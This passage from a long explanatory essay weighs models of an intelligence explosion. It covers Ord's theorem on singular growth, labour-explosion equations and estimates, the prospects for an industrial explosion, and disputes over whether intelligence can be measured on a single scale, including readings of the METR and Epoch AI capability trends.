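Economists' models usually don't show this, because they treat improvement as continuous, with no gap between rounds of feedback. Suppose a capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square. If the feedback is continuous, the capability becomes infinite at the end of the first year. If the system can use its improvements only once a year, the capability is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, more than three million. This growth is faster than any exponential, but the capability never becomes infinite.

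The theorem shows only whether growth is singular, not how dramatic it is. Ord compares two extreme loops, of which only the second is singular. In the first loop, generation *n* takes 1/*n* as long as generation 1, and each generation multiplies the capability by two raised to the power of its current level. In the second, the times shrink only slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01, and the *n*th gain is just 1/*n*.

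Suppose the first generation takes a year in both loops and capability starts at 1. After a little over two years, both loops have completed four generations. Capability in the first loop is now a number with 620 digits, while in the second it has gained about 2. Capability in the second loop goes to infinity, but only after about a hundred years. Anyone living through the first four generations would care much more about the first loop, although under the theorem it counts as the less explosive one.

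The shortening of the loop determines whether growth is singular, but the size of the gains can matter far more over any period people would plan for. Ord recognises that growth can be dangerous without being singular. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### A minimum generation time

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system may take only seconds to rewrite the software that directs its own work, but such loops soon run out of useful improvements if nothing else changes. Better training methods take months, and a successor to the ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips could take decades. AI could shorten all of these times, but probably not below some minimum.

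Suppose that no generation can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new processors. Yudkowsky's series then runs 24, 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 months and so on. If each generation still doubles the speed, the two versions compare as follows:

| Generations completed | Speed compared with the start | Months without a minimum | Months with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
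| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 48 |
| 10 | 1,024 | Just under 48 | 63 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | Just under 48 | 93 |

The minimum makes no difference until the fifth generation. At 48 months, when speed in the original series would have become infinite, the machines are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed grows exponentially, doubling every three months, or growing sixteenfold each year. If each generation added a fixed amount of speed instead of doubling it, growth would be linear.

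With a minimum generation time, the increase is no longer infinite, but it is still a millionfold in less than eight years. The two versions match exactly for the first 45 months, so they are hard to tell apart from early evidence. Ord expects a real intelligence explosion to follow a similar course. Progress would speed up as machines took over more of the research, settle into fast exponential growth once the generation time stopped falling, and level off as the systems ran out of room to improve.

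The minimum time per generation also limits what processing speed can contribute. If the slowest step is a three-month factory process, designers who think a thousand times as fast still have to wait three months. More intelligent designers might find a quicker process, or a way to improve the system without new chips. They could also achieve more in each generation, so that growth continued even if each generation took just as long.

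### Intelligence that produces speed

A more capable AI system can make software run faster. For example, Anthropic asked successive Claude models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The company reports that Claude made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

The processors did not have to change, because Claude found a more efficient way to do the same training. Later models found much better ways than earlier ones. So the result is evidence that design ability can produce speed, whereas Walsh's dog was supposed to gain intelligence from speed. This kind of speed also matters for Ord's theorem, because training is part of each generation, so faster training could make generations shorter.

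But this result is a weak measure of how much faster AI development has become. Anthropic, which sells the models, chose the task, ran the test and reported the result. The size of the gain depends on how slow the original code was. Engineers have already spent years tuning the code that trains the largest models, so there is probably much less to gain there. The task also suits AI well, because a program can check each attempt by timing it.

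Even a 52-fold speedup in training a full-sized model would shorten only part of the generation time. If training took up half of that time, the whole loop would run about twice as fast. The developer could instead let training take as long as before and use the faster code to train a larger, more capable successor.

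## Growth in numbers, efficiency and physical production

A developer who makes an AI system run twice as fast on the same chips could instead run two copies at the original speed. Neither copy would be faster or more intelligent, but together they could do twice the work. Growth in numbers is the oldest form of runaway growth, and it doesn't require intelligence.

### Copying

In good conditions *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, divides about every 20 minutes. At that rate one cell would have about 5 × 10²¹ descendants after a day, and after about 44 hours they would weigh more than the Earth. Such growth would require only that the cells copy themselves and have enough food, but in practice the food soon runs out.

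The size of an elephant herd is also a self-amplifying trait. Charles Darwin calculated in *On the Origin of Species* that a single pair of elephants, the slowest-breeding animals known, could have nearly 19 million living descendants after about 750 years. The herd would double roughly every 32 years, but the last elephants would be no stronger than the first pair.

Copying alone produces exponential growth at most, because it doesn't shorten the doubling time. Growth is super-exponential only if each member multiplies faster as the population gets larger, and crowding usually makes members multiply more slowly.

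It takes more than 20 years to raise and train an engineer, but only minutes to copy a program. But each copy of an AI system needs a computer to run on. If a company's chips can run at most 100,000 copies, another copy achieves nothing until the company gets more chips or makes the program more efficient.

### Kremer on population and ideas

Human numbers seem to have grown faster than copying alone would allow. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer studied estimates of world population over the last million years and found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the size of the population, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recounts. On this rule, if a population of 100 million grows by 0.1% a year, a population of a billion grows by 1%. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the growth is hyperbolic.

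Kremer explained this by the spread of ideas. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once, so technology improves faster in a larger population. Better technology, such as a better plough, then lets the land feed more people. This process doesn't require people to be cleverer than their ancestors. Useful mutations help bacteria in a similar way, but a mutation mainly helps the descendants of the cell that had it, while anyone who sees a plough can copy it.

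Economic output followed a similar course. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* uses estimates compiled by the economist Brad DeLong to list how long world output took to double. The first doubling after the year 0 took about 1,000 years. Later ones took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40 and 20 years, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. The next took 20 years, and the one after that was taking longer still. By then, falling birth rates were breaking the link between better technology and faster population growth.

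The evidence for the early part of this history is weak because the population figures for early millennia are estimates reconstructed later. A few separate jumps, such as the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution, could also have raised growth rates without any steady feedback between population size and ideas.

Kremer also had evidence that depends less on these figures. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and from one another. By 1500, technology was most advanced in Eurasia, which had started with the most people, and least advanced in Tasmania, which had started with the fewest. This fits his explanation, but there are only a few cases, and Eurasia also had more plants and animals that suited farming.

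Growth can be super-exponential even if a larger population speeds it up much less than Kremer's rule implies. Ord imagines a population of AI researchers in which each one's contribution to growth is proportional to the logarithm of their total number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. If their number rose from a thousand to a million in the first year, it would reach a trillion in the second and a trillion trillion in the third. This growth is not singular, because the number would remain finite at every date.

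### The labour explosion

For people, the loop between ideas and numbers runs through food and births. For AI systems it could run through computing efficiency. Recent models of this loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

- dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances.

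With a fixed number of researchers, technology in this model always grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones suggested that technology grew exponentially in reality because better technology allowed the population to grow exponentially too.

Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power, and suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people. The amount of AI labour is then the available computing power, C, multiplied by efficiency, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

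- dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays constant, growth is singular when the exponent of A is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. The result is a labour explosion, in which the amount of AI research work done grows at a runaway rate while the quality of each worker stays the same.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and efficiency doubles. The same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who together do research about 1.52 times as effectively. If β is 0.4, each further percentage gain becomes about 1.32 times as hard, so the growth rate rises by 15%. If β is 0.8, each further gain becomes about 1.74 times as hard, and the growth rate falls by 13%.

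The table shows both cases and the borderline case between them. Efficiency starts at 1, and the growth constant, δC^λ, is 0.5 per year.

| Years | β = 0.4 (exponent 1.2) | β = 0.6 (exponent 1) | β = 0.8 (exponent 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 2.49 |
| 5 | 32 | 12 | 7.6 |
| 9 | 100,000 | 90 | 25 |
| 10 | Infinite | 148 | 32 |

When the exponent is 1.2, the solution is A = (1 − t/10)^(−5), where t is the time in years. The term in brackets falls to zero at ten years, so efficiency becomes infinite at that point. When the exponent is 0.8, the solution is A = (1 + t/10)^5, which stays finite at every date.

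After one year the three cases differ by only about 5%, which is far less than anyone could reliably measure. Ord argues more generally that returns over a limited period can't show whether growth is singular, because the returns may change later. He regards increasing returns as some evidence of an explosion, but not proof.

Real growth could not become infinite, since each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Jones's equation also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, object that infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed an equation in which the current quality of the software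 limits how much extra research can add, but that equation is harder to estimate from data.

### More workers or better workers

Ord says this model describes an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. He thinks it may give a lower bound on what could happen, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But he adds that nobody has yet modelled an intelligence explosion itself.

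Extra workers help only if each is good enough to contribute. Ho and Whitfill argue that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would make little difference to the world. Suppose a researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem on each attempt and can recognise a correct solution. A million independent attempts then have a 63% chance of success. If the researcher has no chance of solving it, more attempts won't help. Copies of the same program may also repeat one another's mistakes, so a million of them may be worth far fewer than a million independent attempts.

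Greater efficiency may also do little to improve some abilities, especially on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Ord suspects that performance on such tasks could level off even with unlimited computing power. So a system could become infinitely efficient, in the model's sense, and still be worse than people at some intellectual work.

Nobody knows how to convert intelligence into numbers of workers. Ho and Whitfill ask whether a researcher who is twice as intelligent is as useful as two ordinary ones, and find little evidence either way. If intelligence is worth much more than numbers, a model based only on the number of workers underestimates the feedback. But intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would weaken the feedback in a true intelligence explosion.

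### Estimates of the feedback

Researchers usually express the condition for a labour explosion as r > 1, where r = λ/β. In the example where λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that if AI automated AI research, the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, found the evidence less clear. They estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training systems by trial and error), using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but the range of uncertainty was wide and extended below 1.

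Counting papers also leaves out contributions from other fields. Modern language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, an idea that drew heavily on computer vision research. Omitting research that contributed to the progress makes the included research look more productive than it was. But r compares growth rates, and the omitted effort may have grown more slowly than the counted effort, in which case a fuller count would raise r.

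Their other method used data from OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. With continuous compounding, OpenAI's spending on computing grew by about 130% a year and its staff by 85%, while the efficiency of language models grew by 110%. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research input. Total input therefore grew by about 115% a year, which gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method has a similar flaw, because OpenAI also uses ideas from academic researchers, whose resources have probably grown more slowly.

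The estimates fall much further once we account for the computing power that experiments need. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but it may not give those researchers more computing power for their experiments. If computing is two-thirds of research input and stays fixed, only the other third grows, and r falls to a third. Ho and Whitfill found that this adjustment put all their estimates below 1. In the example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the exponent of A falls from 1.2 to 0.8, so efficiency after nine years is 25 rather than 100,000.

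Even this calculation assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for a lack of experiments. If they can't, research goes only as fast as the experiments allow, and the feedback fails whatever the value of r. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* accepts that a model with cognitive labour as its only input overstates the case for an explosion if experiments matter. It also calls the model conservative in another respect, because the model holds the supply of chips constant.

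Ho and Whitfill suggest settling some of this with an experiment that gives researchers different computing budgets at random and compares how much progress each group makes. This would measure the effect of computing power more directly than company spending does, though only a few organisations could afford to test the results on the largest models.

A growing supply of chips could make growth much faster. When the exponent is 0.8 and the supply is fixed, efficiency grows more slowly than an exponential. If the supply instead doubles every year, efficiency eventually doubles three times a year. The amount of AI labour, which is computing power multiplied by efficiency, then doubles four times a year, a sixteenfold increase. The feedback is still too weak to cause an explosion on its own, but it greatly multiplies the effect of the extra chips.

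*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes several such connections. In its model, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. As with Burtsev's two laboratories, loops that are too weak to cause an explosion separately can cause one together. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to singular growth within six years.

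They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI automates tasks fast enough. The six-year figure follows from the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed as future research the task of measuring the condition for self-sustaining growth with these economic loops included.

### Machines that build machines

Chips come from factories, and factories need steel, concrete and electricity. The argument for an explosion in physical production is much better than the one about ultrastrong machines. Machines that mine ore, smelt it and assemble the parts could build more machines of the same kind, which would do the same. The capacity for physical production would then amplify itself, as the size of a herd does.

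Machines already help to build machines, but they still need people. Suppose a country has 100,000 workers and 100 factories, each of which needs 100 workers and can build a copy of itself in a year. The number of factories would reach 1,000 in less than three and a half years, then stop growing because no workers would be left to run more. If the factories could also build robots to do the work, the supply of workers would no longer limit growth.

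The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of an economy in which AI can do essentially all work. They found that, in these models, fully automating production so that machines can copy themselves would greatly raise the growth rate even if nothing else changed. Automating research so that machines can improve themselves, as in Good's intelligence explosion, would speed up the transformation but might not be enough to cause it.

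Copying a factory doesn't require any new ideas. The thousandth factory is about as easy to build as the hundredth until land, energy or materials become scarce, while each new discovery may be harder than the last. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill also argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

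Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a "chip production" loop, in which AI increases the number of chips, from a "chip technology" loop, in which AI improves their quality. Better chips can come from the same number of factories, but engineers have to discover how to make them. Both loops give AI systems more computing power, which they can use to do more of the work of producing or improving chips.

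### How fast industry could double

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder explains that he used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast the whole system could copy itself if labour were free. He reached roughly the same answer under conservative assumptions, including heavy regulation.

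Suppose an economy's factories and machines are worth £100 billion and produce goods worth £150 billion a year. If £40 billion of that goes on materials and £10 billion on repairs, £100 billion is left to build more factories and machines, and the economy doubles in a year. If people consumed half of that £100 billion, the economy would grow by 50% a year and take about 1.7 years to double. So doubling every year requires both robots that can do the work and owners who keep reinvesting the output.

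Even a doubling every two years would be very fast by the standards of this debate. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* mentions a definition of "transformative" AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. Output would then double every three or four years.

Davidson and MacAskill also make a case for much shorter doubling times, of about a week. They expect AI systems to direct human workers at first, then robots to build more robots without human help, and finally machines to assemble products atom by atom. Nobody has developed the technology for the last phase, so a doubling time of a week is far more speculative than Binder's figure.

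The gains from the first phase depend on how much good instructions can improve ordinary workers. A reader commenting on *The industrial explosion*, an essay about this kind of growth, relays David Manheim's criticism that the essay assumes workers' productivity follows a bell curve. If the best workers are many times more productive than average, AI systems that taught everyone to work like them could raise output much more than the essay estimates. But some of the best workers' advantage may come from dexterity or experience, which instructions can't easily transfer.

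Production of some types of robot is already growing fast. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. It also estimates that they made 81,000 four-legged robots, doubling every ten months, and 570,000 robot arms, doubling every eight years. Epoch AI warns that the humanoid trend starts from a tiny base and considers the figures for established types more reliable.

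People still design the robots and run the factories, so these figures don't show robots amplifying their own numbers. Robot arms have helped make other machines for decades, and production of the arms takes much longer to double than Binder's automated economy would. The figures do show how fast people can expand production when there is enough demand. Epoch AI found that in the most comparable cases, wartime demand made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast. At those rates, the production of four-legged robots would double every five to eight months.

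### Limits on physical growth

Limited natural resources would eventually stop an industrial explosion, as limited food stops the growth of bacteria. People now use about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, in less than 13 years it would exceed the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Almost all of that energy would end up as heat, which would make the Earth uninhabitable. Long before then, machines would have to use less energy per unit of output, move into space or stop multiplying.

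Moving into space would not restore exponential growth for long. Ord notes that growth beyond the solar system would be slow and cubic. Machines that spread outwards at a constant speed can reach eight times the volume in twice the time, so each eightfold increase takes twice as long as the one before.

The limits on speed are harder to judge. *The industrial explosion* treats the doubling times of living things as an upper bound on how fast machines could multiply. A reader objected that this was like treating a cheetah's speed as an upper bound on a robot's. Evolution need not produce the fastest possible design, so the reader thought biology should instead set a lower bound on machines' maximum speed, since it shows what is already possible.

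The fastest growth that evolution has produced isn't necessarily the fastest possible. But the fact that some bacteria double in 20 minutes doesn't show that industry ever could. A bacterium is only a few thousandths of a millimetre long and finds much of its food ready to use, while industry has to mine its raw materials and turn them into thousands of different parts.

### How much intelligence these loops need

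We can see what each loop requires by imagining that the intelligence of everyone and everything in it stays fixed. Bacteria, elephants and plants would multiply as before. Plants build copies of themselves from air, water, minerals and sunlight, so physical self-reproduction needs no intelligence once a working design exists.

An industrial explosion needs intelligence at the start, because nobody has yet designed an economy that can run without people. Binder's estimate assumes AI that can do human cognitive work. The machines would also need some intelligence later, for example to find a new mine when an old one runs out or to repair an unfamiliar fault. But engineers whose abilities never improved could do all of this, and the economy could still double every year.

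Kremer's loop and the labour explosion also work at a fixed level of intelligence, but that level has to be high enough to produce new ideas. A larger population of oxen, for example, would still not invent a better plough. The same is true of the chip technology loop and the speed explosion.

Growth in numbers, efficiency and physical production can be explosive even if intelligence stays the same. Unlike the growth of a herd, an industrial or labour explosion can start only after someone has built machines that can do the work of human engineers. Fixed intelligence may also limit how far the explosion can go. Doubling the number of engineers can double the number of factories they build, but it won't solve a problem that none of them can understand.

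## Which trait a self-improving system would improve

An AI system that could improve itself in any way could learn to reason better, move to faster processors, run more copies of itself or acquire more resources. I. J. Good expected machines to become ever more intelligent, but that would happen only if the machines, or the people developing them, kept choosing to raise intelligence. Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single thing that anyone could raise.

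### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017, that intelligence is not a single quantity. If it were, he wrote, scientists should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, but they have no evidence of such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at other kinds of thinking. Kelly sees every mind as a bundle of abilities that vary separately, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory.

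Kevin Kelly argued that engineers can't make a machine best at everything, because designs involve trade-offs. Some machines can outrun people and others can outlift them, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Kelly therefore expected many new kinds of mind, none of them better than people at everything.

The trade-off argument is the weaker of the two. Trade-offs limit what engineers can do with a given technology, but better technology can improve several things at once. A modern family car is faster, safer and more economical than one from the 1920s. Even if a general-purpose mind never matched the best specialists, it could still surpass humans, who are also general-purpose.

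Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a more careful version of Kelly's first argument. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals by using information, and count it as more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Turning this into one number requires listing the kinds of task, weighting them and combining the scores. One set of choices might give a system a score of 3.56, and another, about as reasonable, might give a very different score. They add that if nobody can rank systems by intelligence, whatever grows exponentially in an intelligence explosion can't be intelligence.

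Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in practical judgement, while system B scores 60 and 65. If the two abilities count equally, A is ahead by 65 to 62.5. If judgement counts twice as much as mathematics, B is ahead by 63 to 57. The choice of weights can therefore decide which of two close systems ranks higher, but a system that scored 95 and 70 would beat both A and B under any weights, because it is better at both abilities.

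Good's ultraintelligent machine is better than people at everything intellectual, so the objection doesn't apply to his definition. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will develop that way. They expect it to remain what they call "strange intelligence", far above people at some tasks and below them at others. For example, an AI system that normally labels images well can mislabel one that engineers have altered too slightly for people to notice. They compare such errors to optical illusions, which don't prove that people are unintelligent.

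The blogger Scott Alexander defended the ordinary use of the word "intelligence" by comparing it with "strength" in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at lifting, wrestling and almost any other test. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, since each might win some tests. People still find "strength" a useful word because someone who does well on one test usually does well on the others.

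According to Alexander, verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, have a correlation of 0.72, and the grip strengths of a person's two hands have a correlation of 0.76. If these measurements follow bell curves, then of two people, the one with the better verbal score also has the better mathematical score about 76% of the time, and the one with the stronger right grip also has the stronger left grip about 77% of the time. By this standard, intelligence is about as coherent as strength.

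But correlations between people don't show what would happen if someone raised one ability directly. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs because age, health and hormones affect both, but exercising only the arms leaves the legs much the same. Likewise, verbal and mathematical skill may go together in people because they depend on the same brain and the same schooling, but a machine can have one without the other, as with a calculator that does arithmetic but can't read.

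Alexander's better evidence comes from how AI improved. GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, outscored its predecessors on both halves of the SAT. OpenAI achieved this mainly by using a larger network and more data, not by working on each subject separately. Increasing these two things raised many abilities together, though those abilities can still rise at different rates, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect.

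Alexander concluded only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea. He illustrated this with a "strength explosion", in which someone strong enough to open a tightly closed box finds steroids inside and becomes stronger. He also counted adding iodine to people's diets, which raised average IQ by a few points, as a small past intelligence explosion.

One box of steroids gives only one gain, as iodine did, so a runaway would need a series of boxes. If each lid were 10% tighter than the last and each dose added 15% to the person's strength, they could keep opening boxes. If each dose added only 5%, they would get stuck at the second box. Either way, somebody else would have to keep supplying the steroids, because being strong doesn't help anyone make them. Strength may therefore be as good a concept as intelligence without being as good at producing more of itself.

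### A single score for intelligence

Holm and Banerjee (2024), in *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines*, argue that nobody can compare two intelligences without first choosing which tasks matter. People rank themselves above dogs partly because they leave out tasks that depend on smell. Holm and Banerjee cite Chollet's argument, based on the No Free Lunch theorem, that no intelligence is truly universal. According to the theorem, any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems.

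However, most of those possible problems have no pattern at all, so no method can do better than guessing. The world has many patterns, and a system that finds them will do better than one that doesn't. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, built this idea into the definition that Hutter later used, which gives simpler environments more weight. The formula is:

- Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

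Here π is the system and μ is an environment it might have to act in. V(π, μ) is the total reward the system can expect to earn there, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, which covers every environment a computer could simulate.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best one. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Someone who answered 58 on an intelligence test would be marked wrong, although the first four numbers don't rule it out.

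The table applies the formula to two machines in three imaginary environments. One machine plays perfect chess and can do nothing else. The other is a basic learner that earns half the possible reward in two simple games and none at chess.

| Environment | Length of description | Weight | Chess machine's reward | Basic learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First simple game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
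| Second simple game | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.001 | 0.078 |

The learner scores 80 times as high as the chess machine. Legg and Hutter similarly give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it could do only one complicated thing.

But the length of a description depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, describing chess might take only 2 bits, and the chess machine could get the higher score. Legg and Hutter reply that switching between languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable languages. Even so, eight extra bits would reduce an environment's weight by a factor of 256. The formula gives precise weights only after somebody has chosen a language, much as Chilson and Schwitzgebel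 would predict.

No program can calculate K exactly for every environment, which makes it hard to build a practical test, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

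Chollet proposed that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills. If two systems play chess equally well but one needed a tenth of the practice, Chollet would consider that one more intelligent, though a test of chess skill would show no difference. The choice of definition matters for an intelligence explosion because machines could get steadily better at their work by using more data and computing power, without learning any more efficiently.

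An intelligence explosion could start without anyone settling these disputes. Chalmers's argument also works if a narrower capacity, such as programming skill, replaces a general measure of intelligence. But "intelligence" would then be a loose name for whatever abilities happened to rise along with that capacity.

### The same progress on different scales

People who agree on which machines are more intelligent could still disagree about how much more intelligent they are. The computer scientist Ed Felten raised this problem in January 2018 in a series of posts for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University. He pointed out that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess playing strength, a pattern that the survey cited by Thorstad also found.

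Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that exponential increases in intelligence brought only linear increases in design skill. Suppose intelligence starts at 100 and the first gain is 10 points, with later gains proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. By the time intelligence reaches 10,000, the gain is only 20 points, compared with 1,000 under Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Growth would be only slightly faster than linear. Felten thought this kind of diminishing return very plausible.

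Ray Kurzweil had told Kelly something similar. When Kelly asked for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels, and that each new level takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms. Kelly took this to be nearly the opposite of an explosion, because the effort grows exponentially while the results rise one step at a time. But whether he is right depends on how much a machine gains from each level, and Kurzweil gave no unit for measuring that gain.

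Felten's readers raised a similar objection because chess ratings are logarithmic. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he agreed that a scale based on the odds of winning would predict results equally well. But he defended the usual ratings as more natural, because chess officials had adopted them long before the debate about AI and use them to divide players into classes that are each 200 points wide.

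That is a good reason to use the ratings for sorting human players, but it doesn't show that they are the right scale for an intelligence explosion, which depends on how much each machine improves the next. We can't learn that from a chess program's rating on either scale.

Felten also argued that chess ratings have a maximum on any scale, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Suppose a program makes a mistake in one move out of a hundred, and a game lasts 50 moves. It plays about half its games without a mistake and should at least draw those, even against a perfect opponent. That would give it a quarter of the points, which puts it no more than about 200 rating points below perfection. Felten cited research that put the maximum at around 3,600, when the best programs were already at 3,400 to 3,500.

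One reader replied that only the ranking of the players is real, and any numbers attached to it are arbitrary. Felten said this was arguably correct for chess, but that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images a system mislabels. Even for those tasks, more than one scale seems natural. The table shows five imaginary generations of a system, measured in four ways.

| Generation | Tasks per mistake | Logarithm (base 2) | Logarithm of the logarithm | Tasks done correctly |
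|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 93.75% |
| 4 | 256 | 8 | 3 | 99.6% |
| 5 | 65,536 | 16 | 4 | 99.998% |

These four columns describe the same machines, but growth is super-exponential in the first, exponential in the second, linear in the third and slowing to a halt in the fourth. The difference between the last two generations could be enormous for someone running a nuclear power station, while someone using the system to sort holiday photographs would hardly notice it.

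*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that singular growth remains singular on a logarithmic scale, while super-exponential growth may not remain super-exponential. Growth is singular when a quantity passes every finite level before some date. If a quantity does this, so does its logarithm.

But even singular growth can stop looking singular when measured on a scale that has a maximum. If the number of tasks per mistake became infinite next March, the share of tasks done correctly would reach 100% that month. Ord compares this with the early mathematics of black holes, in which a quantity became infinite at the black hole's edge. Physicists needed decades to establish that this was an artefact of the coordinates. He thinks some measures of AI, particularly narrow ones, could become infinite in the same harmless way.

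### Two measures of recent AI

Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen almost linearly since 2024, by about 15 points a year. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or grown about 17-fold each year.

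The index and the time horizon cover largely the same models, though the index's straight line suggests steady progress and the time horizon's exponential curve suggests a runaway. The two measures agree if each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to just under four points on the index. The time horizon also follows a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale.

Neither hours nor index points are obviously units of capability. When a horizon doubles from four hours to eight, it gains as many hours as it had in all the earlier history of computing. If hours measured capability directly, every doubling, which takes about three months, would be as great an advance as everything before it, which is hard to believe. Index points are no better founded. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty together, and the spacing of the points depends on its assumption that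 scores on every test rise along the same type of S-shaped curve.

The index also has no true zero. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version and scores 150 on the current one, because Epoch AI changed the units. So a model that scores 150 is not 20% more capable than one that scores 125. The mix of tests also changes as researchers write new ones to distinguish between the latest models, so part of any trend may come from changes in the tests.

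METR's figures also depend on the tasks it uses. When it updated the tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied yearly growth from roughly tenfold to 17-fold.

Individual estimates are also imprecise. METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, but thought it could be anywhere from 75 to 350 minutes. That range covers more than two doublings, or about 200 days of progress at the recent rate.

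Ord points out that METR's tasks take people 16 hours at most, so they can't measure much longer time horizons. Even an infinite horizon would mean only that a model never failed at tasks like these, which are mostly routine professional work on a computer. The model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning after training.

Both measures are useful for comparing models, and both show large and rapid improvement. But neither directly measures how much better a model is at producing its successor, and Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence about that.

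### What developers select

In 2026, people still make most of the decisions about which traits of an AI system improve. A company decides how large a model to train, which data to use, which answers to reward and which version to release.

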